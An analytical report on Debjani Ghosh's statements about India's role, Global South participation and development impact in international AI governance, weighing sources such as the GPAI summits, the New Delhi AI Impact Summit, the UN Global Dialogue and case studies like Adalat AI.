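# Debjani Ghosh on India's role and the Global South's voice in international AI governance

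## Who Debjani Ghosh is and where the views were stated

Debjani Ghosh is an Indian technology executive turned policy adviser. Ghosh ran the American chipmaker Intel's South Asian business, then led NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, and now works at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. In talks and interviews, Ghosh has addressed three arguments about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. The arguments are that the Global South should help write the rules, that the world should judge AI by what it does for development, and that India can stand between the American, European and Chinese approaches.

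The evidence is mostly short and consists of quotations in news reports, a few interviews, a podcast and one long talk that a listener wrote up. Readers therefore need to know who employed Ghosh at the time of each statement and who wrote it down.

### An industry post, then a government one

Ghosh started at Intel and rose to managing director for South Asia, according to Storyboard18's *Debjani Ghosh moves on from Nasscom; Rajesh Nambiar to lead as president* (2024). Before NASSCOM, Ghosh also headed another trade body, the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT), according to NASSCOM's own biography, *Debjani Ghosh*. Ghosh became NASSCOM's president in April 2018. Tech Observer's *Former Intel South Asia boss Debjani Ghosh succeeds R Chandrashekhar at NASSCOM* (2018) described India's IT sector as a $167 billion industry under strain from weak demand and US government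 pressure on Indian companies to hire local staff in America.

NASSCOM represents more than 2,800 companies, according to *Debjani Ghosh*, a profile from the Indian School of Business that also lists work with governments on policy as part of the president's job. Some of those members are multinationals, so NASSCOM can't simply be seen as India's champion against foreign technology firms. Storyboard18 reports that one of Ghosh's three priorities as president was working with governments around the world to open opportunities for Indian IT firms. Companies that sell abroad must follow foreign rules, so their association has commercial reasons to want a say in them. This is an inference from NASSCOM's work, not something Ghosh said in those terms, but it is a good reason to read the statements from the NASSCOM years as partly an argument on the industry's behalf.

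Unlike NASSCOM, NITI Aayog works for the Indian government. Ghosh is a Distinguished Fellow there, a title that can come with a fixed term. Indian Masterminds' *NITI Aayog Appoints 4 Distinguished Fellows* (2023) reported four appointments of one year each. Ghosh held both posts for some months of 2024. Storyboard18 already described Ghosh as a NITI Aayog fellow in August 2024, and Shinde, in *Rajesh Nambiar appointed nasscom president-designate, succeeds Ghosh*, gave November 2024 as the end of the NASSCOM term.

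Ghosh is chief architect of NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub. The *Frontier Tech Hub* page describes the unit's task as anticipating large shifts in technology and preparing India to use them for inclusive growth, supply chain resilience and national security. These goals are national, and the page's closest reference to other developing countries is an objective to spread the Hub's work globally. The Hub lists only 13 staff, one of them on secondment from industry, but Anand S (2026) reports in *The Decade That Will Decide Everything* that it sends a scan of coming technologies to the Prime Minister's Office every six months.

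Ghosh continued to make the industry's case after leaving NASSCOM. In *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat*, a podcast from the research centre Carnegie India (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), she defends Indian technology services companies against people who have dismissed them, and expects the companies to recover again. The host, Nidhi Singh, mentions a Frontier Tech Hub roadmap that aims to almost triple the sector to more than $750 billion by 2035. Ghosh's later statements can therefore still reflect the industry's concerns, even when they carry a government affiliation.

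Being a think tank fellow does not make Ghosh's statement official policy. Fellows advise, while ministers set India's position and the electronics ministry runs the AI summits that India hosts. Ghosh did have a formal role at the most recent summit, as co-chair of a working group with the Netherlands and Indonesia.

### Two terms

The Global South is a political grouping of the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. No treaty or official list defines its membership. Indian officials count India as a member and often present it as a voice for the rest, though members' stakes in AI differ greatly. India has a large software industry and firms that sell technology services abroad. Many other members mainly buy technology from abroad, so rules that suit India as a seller may not suit them.

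Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of digital systems that many services share. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, which lets people prove who they are, and UPI, which lets them send money between bank accounts. Each does one basic job, and banks, government offices and private companies build their own services on top of it, so a new payment app does not need its own network of banks. Ghosh described this to Singh as a minimal set of shared rails that leaves the rest to the wider ecosystem. Ghosh cites the approach repeatedly when discussing AI, usually as proof that India can bring technology to its whole population.

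### The forums

Ghosh has made these remarks at very different kinds of event, and none of the events makes binding law.

Ghosh spoke as NASSCOM president at the World Economic Forum's January 2024 meeting in Davos, Switzerland. The annual meeting brings together corporate leaders, policymakers and others, and India sends a large delegation. According to *Credible India*, from the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a government minister led the 2024 delegation and CII coordinated the business agenda.

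The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body, founded in June 2020, that brings officials and experts together on responsible uses of AI. By the time of its New Delhi summit in December 2023, it had 29 members, made up of 28 countries and the European Union, according to *India to host annual GPAI Summit 2023*. The members included the United States, France, Japan and India but not China, as Rajiv Bhatia pointed out in Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023). India chaired the body in 2024. At a meeting in New Delhi that July, GPAI agreed to an integrated partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Indian government's report on the meeting, available from GPAI, puts the combined membership at 44 countries and says that developing economies may join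 if they commit to the OECD's existing recommendation on AI.

The global AI summits are a separate series, held at Bletchley in Britain in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Beyond 'Safety'*). Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, count 28 states at the first summit and report that India co-chaired the one in Paris. Over 80 countries sent delegations to New Delhi, according to Rai (2026) in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South. Kumar also notes that the focus shifted from "safety" at the early meetings to "impact", the word India put in its summit's title.

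Ghosh has also appeared at events of Carnegie India, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. Its Global Technology Summit is not fully independent of the Indian government, since India's foreign ministry co-hosted at least the 2023 edition, according to Carnegie Endowment's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023).

### Did Ghosh speak at GPAI?

For an argument about who writes the rules, GPAI would be the natural place to look. The evidence there is disappointing.

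NeGD's *Event Schedule*, the official programme of the December 2023 summit, lists Ghosh as one of six speakers in a public session called "Safe and Trustworthy AI". Others on the panel came from Mastercard, IBM and the Council of Europe's AI committee. NeGD's *Agenda* (2023) places the session on the afternoon of 14 December and gives its purpose as identifying threats, challenges and opportunities for industry and governments. A different panel was due to discuss the global AI divide in another room during the same two hours. It included a Tanzanian member of parliament but not Ghosh.

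A programme shows only whom the organisers expected. No transcript or report of what Ghosh said at the session has come to light. India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023) reports that the organisers streamed the public sessions live, so a recording may exist. Until someone finds one, the 2023 summit provides no evidence of Ghosh's views.

India held its Global IndiaAI Summit on 3 and 4 July 2024 alongside the GPAI meeting, and Ghosh, still NASSCOM president, gave remarks at the opening ceremony. The two available accounts of these remarks, both from the government, differ slightly. In the official report's summary, Ghosh named three truths about AI: it is transformative, investors still have to reconcile their spending with returns, and people should not treat it as a magic bullet. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2024), reported two "parallel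 truths", the promise and the uncertain return on investment. The portal's article also puts the budget of India's national AI programme at $11.2 billion, against $1.25 billion in the official report, so its figures should be treated with caution.

Both versions include the line that AI belongs in the human loop rather than humans in the AI loop, so it is safe to credit Ghosh with it. Neither includes any comment from Ghosh on which countries should write the rules. Others at the event, including India's electronics secretary, S. Krishnan, and a Japanese vice-minister, Hiroshi Yoshida, discussed the Global South's role in AI governance, but they were speaking for themselves.

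### How far to trust the record

Speakers could also be mixed up in the source for Davos. *From navigating global headwinds to endorsing responsible AI* (Chhabria, 2024), an article on the Forum's own website, covers the whole Indian delegation and gives Ghosh a few sentences. Smriti Irani, then a government minister, is the source of its line about India as a bridge between the Global North and the Global South, although the line would fit well in an account of Ghosh's thinking.

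Several later statements reached print through two Indian news agencies, ANI and IANS, whose copy newspapers ran as it arrived. The Tribune's *Debjani Ghosh delves upon India's AI potential at Carnegie Global Tech Summit*, on a panel of April 2025, carries a notice that the paper's staff had not edited it. Similar notices appear under The Free Press Journal's *India Prepared To Lead For Large-Scale Adoption Of AI* (2025) and Lokmat Times' *Building AI infra not enough* (2026). The same story in a second newspaper is therefore not independent confirmation. The reports' own wording can also differ from Ghosh's quoted remarks. The Free Press Journal's headline describes India as prepared to lead, and the agency's opening sentence attributes that view to Ghosh, but she does not put it that way in any of the quoted remarks, which concern job losses, support for small businesses, and the turn from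 AI's promise to its impact.

Anand S wrote the fullest account of a single talk, after hearing Ghosh address senior civil servants at their training academy in Mussoorie on 8 April 2026. It includes long quotations, pictures of the slides and a question session more challenging than most of the interviews, in which officers pressed Ghosh on India's record with new technologies. The account is also dramatised, with many silences and pauses, and some of its quotations read more like text from a slide. Anand S calls Ghosh a former president of IESA, a semiconductor industry association. NASSCOM's biography lists no such post, so this is probably a mistake for NASSCOM or perhaps MAIT. The mistake does not discredit the rest, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of any one sentence.

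The July 2026 podcast is better evidence because it gives both the questions and the answers at length. Carnegie India warns that the software-generated transcript may contain errors, so it is safer to check exact wording against the audio. This matters most for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control without foreign permission, because Ghosh's April and July remarks on it are not easy to reconcile.

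The last item is a news agency report, IANS's *AI era demands leadership as mission focused on human benefit* (2026). It includes a few lines from Ghosh about leadership and the benefit of citizens, but nothing about international rules.

| Date | Forum | Ghosh's post | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | World Economic Forum, Davos | President, NASSCOM | Organiser's article with short quotations (Chhabria) |
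| 3 July 2024 | Global IndiaAI Summit, with the GPAI meeting | President, NASSCOM | Official summary (GPAI); government news item with quotations (IndiaAI) |
| 11 April 2025 | Carnegie Global Technology Summit | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Agency report of a panel (The Tribune) |
| 10 December 2025 | ANI interview | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Agency interview (The Free Press Journal) |
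| 17 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Agency interview (Lokmat Times) |
| 8 April 2026 | Talk to civil servants, Mussoorie | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Attendee's write-up (Anand S) |
| 2 July 2026 | Carnegie India podcast | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Machine-made transcript (Singh and Ghosh) |
| 17 November 2026 | Event on leadership, New Delhi | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Agency report (IANS) |

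The table lists the post Ghosh held at the time of each statement, because online biographies can be out of date. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Debjani Ghosh* page gives the NITI Aayog fellowship in its heading, but the text below still lists Ghosh as president of NASSCOM.

The table also leaves out a group of 2026 opinion articles that NITI Aayog lists on its website without naming who wrote them. One is titled "New benchmark for AI's success must be impact", which is close to what Ghosh told ANI in December 2025. Ghosh writes articles and mentioned a new one in the podcast, but the similar title is not enough evidence to credit Ghosh with this one.

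## Why the Global South should help write the rules for AI

People who call for "inclusive" AI governance can mean three different things. Some want poorer countries to take part when governments and standards bodies make the rules. Some want rules that fit poorer countries' conditions, such as weak internet connections, many languages and small regulators, whoever writes them. And some want AI's benefits to reach poorer people. A country can achieve one of these goals without the others. For example, a small country's minister could sign a declaration that does nothing for the country's farmers, while a foreign company's app could help those farmers even though their government has no say over it.

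Ghosh often talks about inclusion, and she nearly always means sharing the benefits of technology. A few of her remarks are about making technology fit its users, rather than making rules fit a country. Her best-documented remarks on inclusion don't directly call for the Global South to help write the rules, so anyone who credits her with that argument has to supply part of it.

### What Ghosh said about inclusion

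At Davos in January 2024, Ghosh spoke about making AI scalable, which presumably means getting it from small trials to very large numbers of people. According to Chhabria, she considered trust and inclusion crucial to this. "And that's where the world will benefit by looking at India," she said. She added that it would also require a workforce at ease with digital tools. She called the young population India's "biggest differentiator" and said that India could teach young people the basics of responsible use, "because we are building technology to solve problems".

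Others at Davos that week talked about the rules themselves. The UN Secretary-General wanted more effort on AI governance, Britain's finance minister wanted "light touch" regulation, and Smriti Irani wanted countries to agree on watermarks for AI products. The article doesn't quote Ghosh on any of these proposals. Her remarks present India as an example for other countries to study, but India can set an example without other countries getting a say in the rules.

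Ghosh made a similar point that March in DIGITIMES Asia's *End the AI hype and get deploying, says India's NASSCOM President*, this time calling it her personal view, not NASSCOM's. She said that trust in technology needs an open ecosystem, "and not a few companies doing all the work". This comes closer to a claim about power, but it is about who builds the technology. She cited India's digital public infrastructure as evidence.

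Ghosh's fullest NASSCOM-era statement is a 2023 Deloitte podcast interview, *Ignite your AI curiosity with Debjani Ghosh*. Ghosh wanted trust and inclusion built into the design of technology and named the barriers as language, culture and access. Many rural Indians have only basic phones, so a service has to work on those and with little bandwidth. Ghosh also recalled a meeting at which ministers, companies and academics agreed on the slogan "AI for All", later the title of a NITI Aayog strategy paper. They were discussing how to approach AI from an Indian perspective, so "all" seems to have meant all Indians. Ghosh said India would share its lessons with other countries through its G20 presidency and wondered what it could bring to global platforms such as GPAI.

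At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Ghosh told IANS that everything India has built is "inclusion first". She said India starts at the grassroots so that "women at the bottom of society benefit first", and that it also encourages women to create technology as entrepreneurs and developers. She was proud that India was hosting the first global AI summit in the Global South, but the IANS report includes nothing from her about what Global South countries should decide there.

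### The argument step by step

A full argument for a seat needs five steps. Ghosh stated one of them plainly and another in substance. The other three are reconstruction.

| Step | Did Ghosh state it? | Nearest remark |
|---|---|---|
| AI affects people everywhere | In substance | AI already touches every part of daily life (Deloitte) |
| Rules made by a few countries miss the conditions of the rest | No | Many models built for Indian languages don't know enough about Indian culture (DIGITIMES Asia) |
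| Adoption depends on trust | Yes | Trust and inclusion are crucial for AI to scale (Chhabria) |
| People trust rules more if their own country helped to write them | No | Trusted technology needs an open ecosystem (DIGITIMES Asia) |
| So the absent countries should take part in making the rules | No | India can bring its lessons to global platforms (Deloitte) |

Some independent evidence supports the claim that rules written by a few countries fail to address conditions in other countries. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that the major AI governance initiatives paid little attention to topics that matter greatly in some regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. But this finding is about which topics the initiatives cover, and a rule can still suit a country that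 had no part in drafting it.

The weakest step in the argument is the link between trusting the rules and helping to write them. People all over the world board aircraft and use phones built to technical standards that their own governments barely influenced. They seem to want evidence that the technology works and someone to complain to if it doesn't.

The argument is stronger when it rests on what governments will enforce rather than on users' trust. The UN advisory body argues that AI rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and to deal with incidents that cross borders, and that any "red lines" will hold only with global buy-in. A government that didn't help write a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to share the drafting, though this is the UN body's argument, not Ghosh's.

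### How many countries are absent

The same UN report is the source of the figure that people usually cite on exclusion. The advisory body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 member states had joined. Seven countries were parties to all seven initiatives, and 118 countries were parties to none. The sample consisted of:

- the OECD and G20 principles on AI (both 2019);
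- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022);
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies (2023);
- the declarations from the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summits.

The 118 countries include 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies.

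For most of the initiatives in the sample, being a party means endorsing a document, which takes much less involvement than writing it. The count also leaves out regional agreements and UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Mishra (2025), in *Responsible AI & Global Governance*, therefore goes too far in calling the 118 countries "entirely excluded" from shaping AI. The claim that only seven countries participate meaningfully is also too strong, since another 68 had joined between one and six of the initiatives.

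The figure of seven is also partly a product of the sample. Only G7 members could sign the G7 statement, so no other country could have appeared in all seven texts. The figure of 118 doesn't have this problem, because dropping the G7 and G20 texts couldn't lower it. A country absent from all seven texts is also absent from the other five.

India is not one of the 118 absent countries, since it belongs to both the G20 and GPAI. Most of the 118 have little AI industry. In slides on the same findings, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counts only nine of the top 60 AI nations among them. The exclusion is real, but it mainly affects other countries, and India already belongs to several of the groups they are missing from.

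### What the UN has changed since

The General Assembly has since created two bodies meant to close this gap: a scientific panel that reviews the evidence on AI every year, and the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting open to every member state. It agreed on both by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, repeated the bloc's call for their "fair inclusion" in shaping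 AI governance. The panel's members serve as individuals and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. According to IISD, their first report, in July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva that same month. If all were UN members, at most 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries in the 2024 count must have attended. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next one, in New York in May 2027. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and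 inclusive AI* (2026).

The UN's Global Dialogue has done a lot to broaden participation but so far very little to set rules. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the Dialogue for its consultations, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they point out that it has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments and that the United States, home to much of the industry, was absent.

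Developing countries do not regard the matter as settled either. In September 2026, two months after Geneva, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to their receiving standards they had not properly helped create, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported. Her statement, on behalf of one of the poorest countries, gives the full argument for a seat much more clearly than any of Ghosh's.

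### Can India speak for the Global South?

Mishra calls India the "de facto leader" of the Global South on AI. Ghosh doesn't go that far in her quoted remarks, but the claim is common in India. The obvious objection is that India has its own interests and nobody elected it to lead. The New Delhi summit is the best test so far of whether India can turn its position into something other developing countries want.

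The summit's main product was the New Delhi Declaration. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, skills, and energy-efficient systems, and it refers to several voluntary projects, including the Global AI Impact Commons. The declaration had 92 signatories by March 2026, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries. In the UN's count, 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least some countries that had joined none of them must have signed the declaration.

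The declaration is not binding. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* describes the signatories as more representative than before but calls the governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin". Research ICT Africa also regrets that the summit formed no new coalition of countries, whereas the Paris summit produced one on AI and the environment. The organisation's own priorities include community-controlled data in local languages and protection from harms such as targeted hate and interference in elections. These priorities overlap with Ghosh's themes on language but hardly at all on harm.

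African voices at the summit also differed from Ghosh on speed. Ghosh told DIGITIMES Asia that it was time to get serious about deploying AI at scale. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, reported that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, said she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down and asked whose idea of its pace people were listening to. Adams also called the lack of civil society engagement a "democratic deficiency". Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, a pan-African digital body, said that no African country could build the foundations of AI alone. His point supports pooling resources within Africa, which doesn't require India to speak for African countries.

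Other critics doubt India's motives. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* argues that the government seemed content with a place among the powerful and with investment from large technology companies, when it could have championed a fairer system.

The best reply is that India can host other countries without speaking for all of them. In its brief, the South Centre judges the summit a success on these terms because it gave developing countries a large platform and put their priorities into a text that the UN can now refine. Despite her criticism, Adams also thought that holding the summit in the Global South could help stop a handful of countries from setting the rules.

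This reply supports India's role as a convenor, but not the stronger claim that India speaks for the rest of the Global South. The Global Dialogue has made that claim harder to defend, because Congo and Bangladesh can now send their own ministers.

### Inclusion and voluntary rules

Another objection is that Ghosh's former employer, NASSCOM, is a trade association, which can sincerely want more countries to help write the rules and still prefer that those rules not be binding. Voluntary rules would be cheaper for NASSCOM's members, both foreign and Indian.

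NASSCOM's main work on the subject under Ghosh was its Responsible AI Resource Kit, which it describes as "self-regulation guidance and tools" for industry. It developed the kit with technology and management companies, and staff from Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte spoke at the launch alongside officials, lawyers and academics. Ghosh told Deloitte that the kit adds checkpoints throughout the life of an AI system, from design to marketing, to help people notice and correct their unconscious biases. She believed that most people would correct their biases once they noticed them. For those who don't, she described accountability from the chief executive down, which still leaves enforcement to the company.

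Ghosh also said that anyone in any country could use the kit. This is generous, and useful to a firm in a country with no AI regulator. But companies working in India wrote this guidance for use everywhere, so a critic could make the same complaint about it that the Global South makes about rules from Brussels or Washington.

Ghosh expressed mixed views on regulation in the interviews. She told Deloitte that companies "can't wait to be regulated" before showing that they are trustworthy, and that NASSCOM wanted predictable regulation that worked for both sides. She told DIGITIMES Asia she was worried that governments were looking at regulation in terms of existential risk. "We cannot approach regulation from the lens of fear," she said. She proposed starting from opportunity instead, "with the right oversight", but did not say what that oversight would be. These are general attitudes, and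 any written submissions the trade body made to ministries would be better evidence of what it asked for.

In Ghosh's defence, she never said that voluntary measures should replace law. She told Deloitte that part of her role was to ask whether India was doing enough to self-regulate "and also to regulate as a country". Companies can adopt a voluntary code this year, while a law may take several years. Binding global rules may not have been achievable anyway. According to Davison, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

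Still, voluntary rules weaken the case for inclusion, because joining negotiations matters less when they cannot produce rules that companies must obey. At New Delhi, for example, companies promised to share insights into how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. The South Centre's brief names the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary process that came from the G7, as one channel for reporting their progress.

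Ghosh's preference for opportunity over fear also dates from early 2024, and many developing countries now give risk as a reason for wanting a say. Dunya News linked the concerns that African, Asian and Latin American leaders raised at the UN in September 2026 to several AI safety breaches. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked at the UN who bears AI's risks and who is accountable when it does harm. Under a self-regulation kit, accountability falls mostly on the company that built or used the system.

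## Judging AI by what it does for development

Ghosh has said much more about what AI should achieve than about who should write its rules. In December 2025, two months before the New Delhi summit, she told ANI that it was time to shift the narrative "from promise to real impact creation", The Free Press Journal reported. At the summit, she told IANS that building AI infrastructure was not enough and that it had to transform people's lives on a large scale, in a report carried by Udaya News.

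Governments usually measure AI by inputs such as money and chips, because those are easy to count, and they did so at the New Delhi summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports about 600,000 visitors, more than $200 billion in investment announcements and an Indian target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026, none of which counts as impact by Ghosh's standard.

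### The working group and its missing definition

Ghosh co-chaired the summit's working group on AI for Economic Growth and Social Good with the Netherlands and Indonesia. In Singh and Ghosh, she says the group had just one problem to solve, how to "unlock the pathways to impact creation". She thought every country, rich or poor, was still starting out, so framing the problem this way caused no major disagreements.

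When members began discussing examples, they found that nearly everyone in the room defined impact differently. Ghosh called this a big "aha". Without a shared definition, she said, someone will claim, "I did a pilot, and that is impact." She also noticed that the examples were all about the technology and hardly about people.

This account is one co-chair's recollection, given more than four months after the summit. The easy agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because people can readily agree on a goal they each define differently.

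Ghosh's remarks add up to a test. She didn't number the steps, so the order here is a reconstruction:

1. Start from a problem, and check that the people who will use the tool care about it.
2. Name the change it should make in people's lives, such as better livelihoods or longer, healthier lives.
3. Show that the change has happened. An innovation or a pilot is not enough.

The test leaves out how big the change must be, who checks it and what to compare it with. Suppose farmers earn more in the year they start using a crop-advice app. If the rains were also good that year, nobody can tell how much the app contributed without looking at similar farmers who didn't have it. The test also doesn't account for harm, so a tool that helps most farmers and ruins a few could pass.

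Dismissing pilots can also go too far. Whether a tool works is a separate question from how many people it reaches, and a small pilot with a proper comparison group may be better evidence that it works than a national rollout without one. Ghosh was objecting, fairly, to people who treat running a pilot as an achievement in itself.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The group's best-known product is the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary online collection of AI success stories that launched with more than 80 entries from over 30 countries. It is meant to let a country with overstretched hospitals, for example, copy what already works in similar hospitals elsewhere. Singh and colleagues write that many AI projects stay in "pilot purgatory", where trials succeed but nobody expands them. Each entry therefore follows a standard format that lists outcomes, partners, measures of impact, and the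 money, staff and technology another country would need.

Ghosh said the group had to be "very selective" because many of the submissions were innovation stories, not impact stories. No selection criteria appear to have been published, so outsiders can't tell how strictly the group applied this distinction or whether anyone checked the figures. The Commons may be separate from a platform of over 200 AI impact stories that Sachi Chopra, of NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub, described at the summit.

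Singh asked how anyone would know in five years whether the Commons had worked. Ghosh said she would look at how many countries adopt the stories in their communities, how many contribute their own and how the wider ecosystem takes part. These all measure activity, and a country could copy ten projects from the Commons without any of them helping anyone. Ghosh's own test of what AI does for development would require someone to measure the results again in the new country.

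Singh and colleagues worry more about upkeep. Verifying new submissions and updating old ones takes a permanent institution and steady funding. They also suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that did harm or stopped. This would make the Commons much more useful to a health minister, who could now read about two countries where a tool worked and never learn of ten where it didn't.

### One entry: Adalat AI

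Adalat AI is an Indian nonprofit that makes speech-to-text software for courts. Singh and colleagues use its entry in the Commons as their example of a "proven and scalable model".

People care about this problem. In Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), the transcript of a talk, co-founder Arghya Bhattacharya says that India has about 50 million pending cases and that 90% of its courts have no stenographer. Judges write down testimony by hand while the court waits. About three in four prisoners are waiting for their next hearing.

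Bhattacharya says judges who could record three witness depositions a day can now record six to eight. He also says cases finish 30–50% sooner, which is much closer to the kind of change Ghosh wants. But he describes this as what happens "when you do this for all the judges in the country", so it seems to be at least partly a projection. Cases also wait for lawyers, witnesses and free dates. If recording testimony took up a fifth of a case's length, doing it twice as fast would shorten the case by only a tenth.

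The published evidence is weaker than some descriptions of it. Stanford's summary of the talk says that randomised controlled trials have demonstrated the productivity gains, but Bhattacharya says in the talk that the nonprofit is still running a full-scale trial. In *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a pilot in the state of Odisha that randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to work with or without the software. A state-wide trial is due to follow and will measure case disposals, adjournments and the quality of judgments. The page gives no results from either. Fast Forward's *Utkarsh Saxena Brings AI to the Courtroom in Service of Humanity* (2026) nevertheless presents the 30–50% reduction as a fact, without citing a study.

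Adalat AI is clearly past the pilot stage. Bhattacharya said it was in more than 4,000 courtrooms across nine states. Kerala's High Court told all lower courts in the state to use it for witness depositions from November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). The order shows that courts are adopting the tool, but not that they benefit from it. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026) found AI use in Indian courts "ad hoc and poorly documented", which makes efficiency gains hard to judge.

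So the entry passes the first step of Ghosh's test and names a worthwhile outcome, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that it has happened, though the trials may well do so. Meanwhile, Singh and colleagues report that African courts are piloting the software, so Adalat AI could count as a success for the Commons before anyone has published proof that it shortens cases in India.

Courts can run this kind of test. Researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in 118 courts, and an AI system helped the judges clear backlogs, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The result is encouraging for AI in courts generally, but it isn't evidence about Adalat AI's software.

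### The argument from Aadhaar and UPI

Singh also asked what stops a good AI tool built in Bengaluru from reaching a farmer or a district hospital. Ghosh answered by citing Aadhaar and UPI, which are part of India's digital public infrastructure. She argued that they reached almost everyone because their designers started with a problem, kept the product simple and built only a shared minimum, leaving other organisations to add services. She said developers should start at the grassroots, because watering down a product designed for people at the top won't get it to those at the bottom. She also said they should fit AI into a farmer's existing routine.

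Much of this is accurate. Aadhaar and UPI each had a clear job, and people can use them without understanding the technology. "Every citizen" is too strong for UPI, which has hundreds of millions of users in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. "Grassroots" can only describe the people the systems were designed for, since a government agency built Aadhaar, and a national payments company backed by the central bank and commercial banks built UPI.

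Ghosh's account of Aadhaar's technology is misleading. She said its designers could have chosen something fancy but used "the good old QR code". Aadhaar cards carry a QR code, which people can use to check the details offline, but the system is built on a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. Matching these for more than a billion people takes complex technology. The remark fits UPI better, since customers scan QR codes in shops to pay. Ghosh may have confused the two, or the automated transcript may have garbled her answer.

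Ghosh also did not mention that the government requires Aadhaar for many welfare benefits, so the number of users doesn't show how many would have chosen it. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), from the AI Now Institute, an American institute critical of the AI industry, Usha Ramanathan describes a mandatory ID, almost certainly Aadhaar, that had "no feedback loop". "It was up to people to make it work," she says. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, also from AI Now, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) expect AI projects to repeat the failures of India's digital systems by excluding poor, elderly and other marginalised people and shifting costs onto them. Ghosh claims the opposite, that women at the bottom of society benefit first.

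*The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, is more sympathetic. It credits Aadhaar and UPI with giving millions of people access to services but acknowledges problems with privacy and problems for people who lack documents or digital access. The post argues that other countries will face the same problems, so they can learn from India's attempts to fix them.

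The comparison with AI works best for distribution. An AI service for farmers also needs a simple interface, and it can use existing identity and payment systems. The comparison works less well for reliability. People usually find out quickly when a payment fails, but a farmer may not discover that pesticide advice was wrong until the crop dies. An AI tool can also work well in Hindi and badly in a language with fewer speakers, or change when its developer updates the model.

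This makes it harder to apply one of Ghosh's favourite ideas, that the best AI is invisible, "as long as it is safe". She says the group went on to discuss how people can trust a system they don't notice. Invisibility in a payment app is mostly a convenience, but a family that loses a benefit because of an AI system needs to know the system exists to know what to challenge.

### Income, jobs and skills

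India's national goal of becoming a developed country by 2047, the centenary of its independence, is behind all this. Ghosh wants income per person to reach around $15,000 to $18,000, which she thinks matters more than the $30 trillion economy people usually discuss as the goal. Income per person is now a little under $3,000, so it would have to grow roughly 8% or 9% a year in dollar terms for two decades. Ghosh says that small improvements in how people already work can't achieve this, and that technology has to move people into better-paid jobs.

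Ghosh spoke of raising "every human being's per capita income", but income per person is an average. It can rise while most people gain little, and it doesn't measure how much AI contributed. She partly deals with this by adding health, education and skills to the goal, and calls a country that is rich but not healthy or wise "a terrible world".

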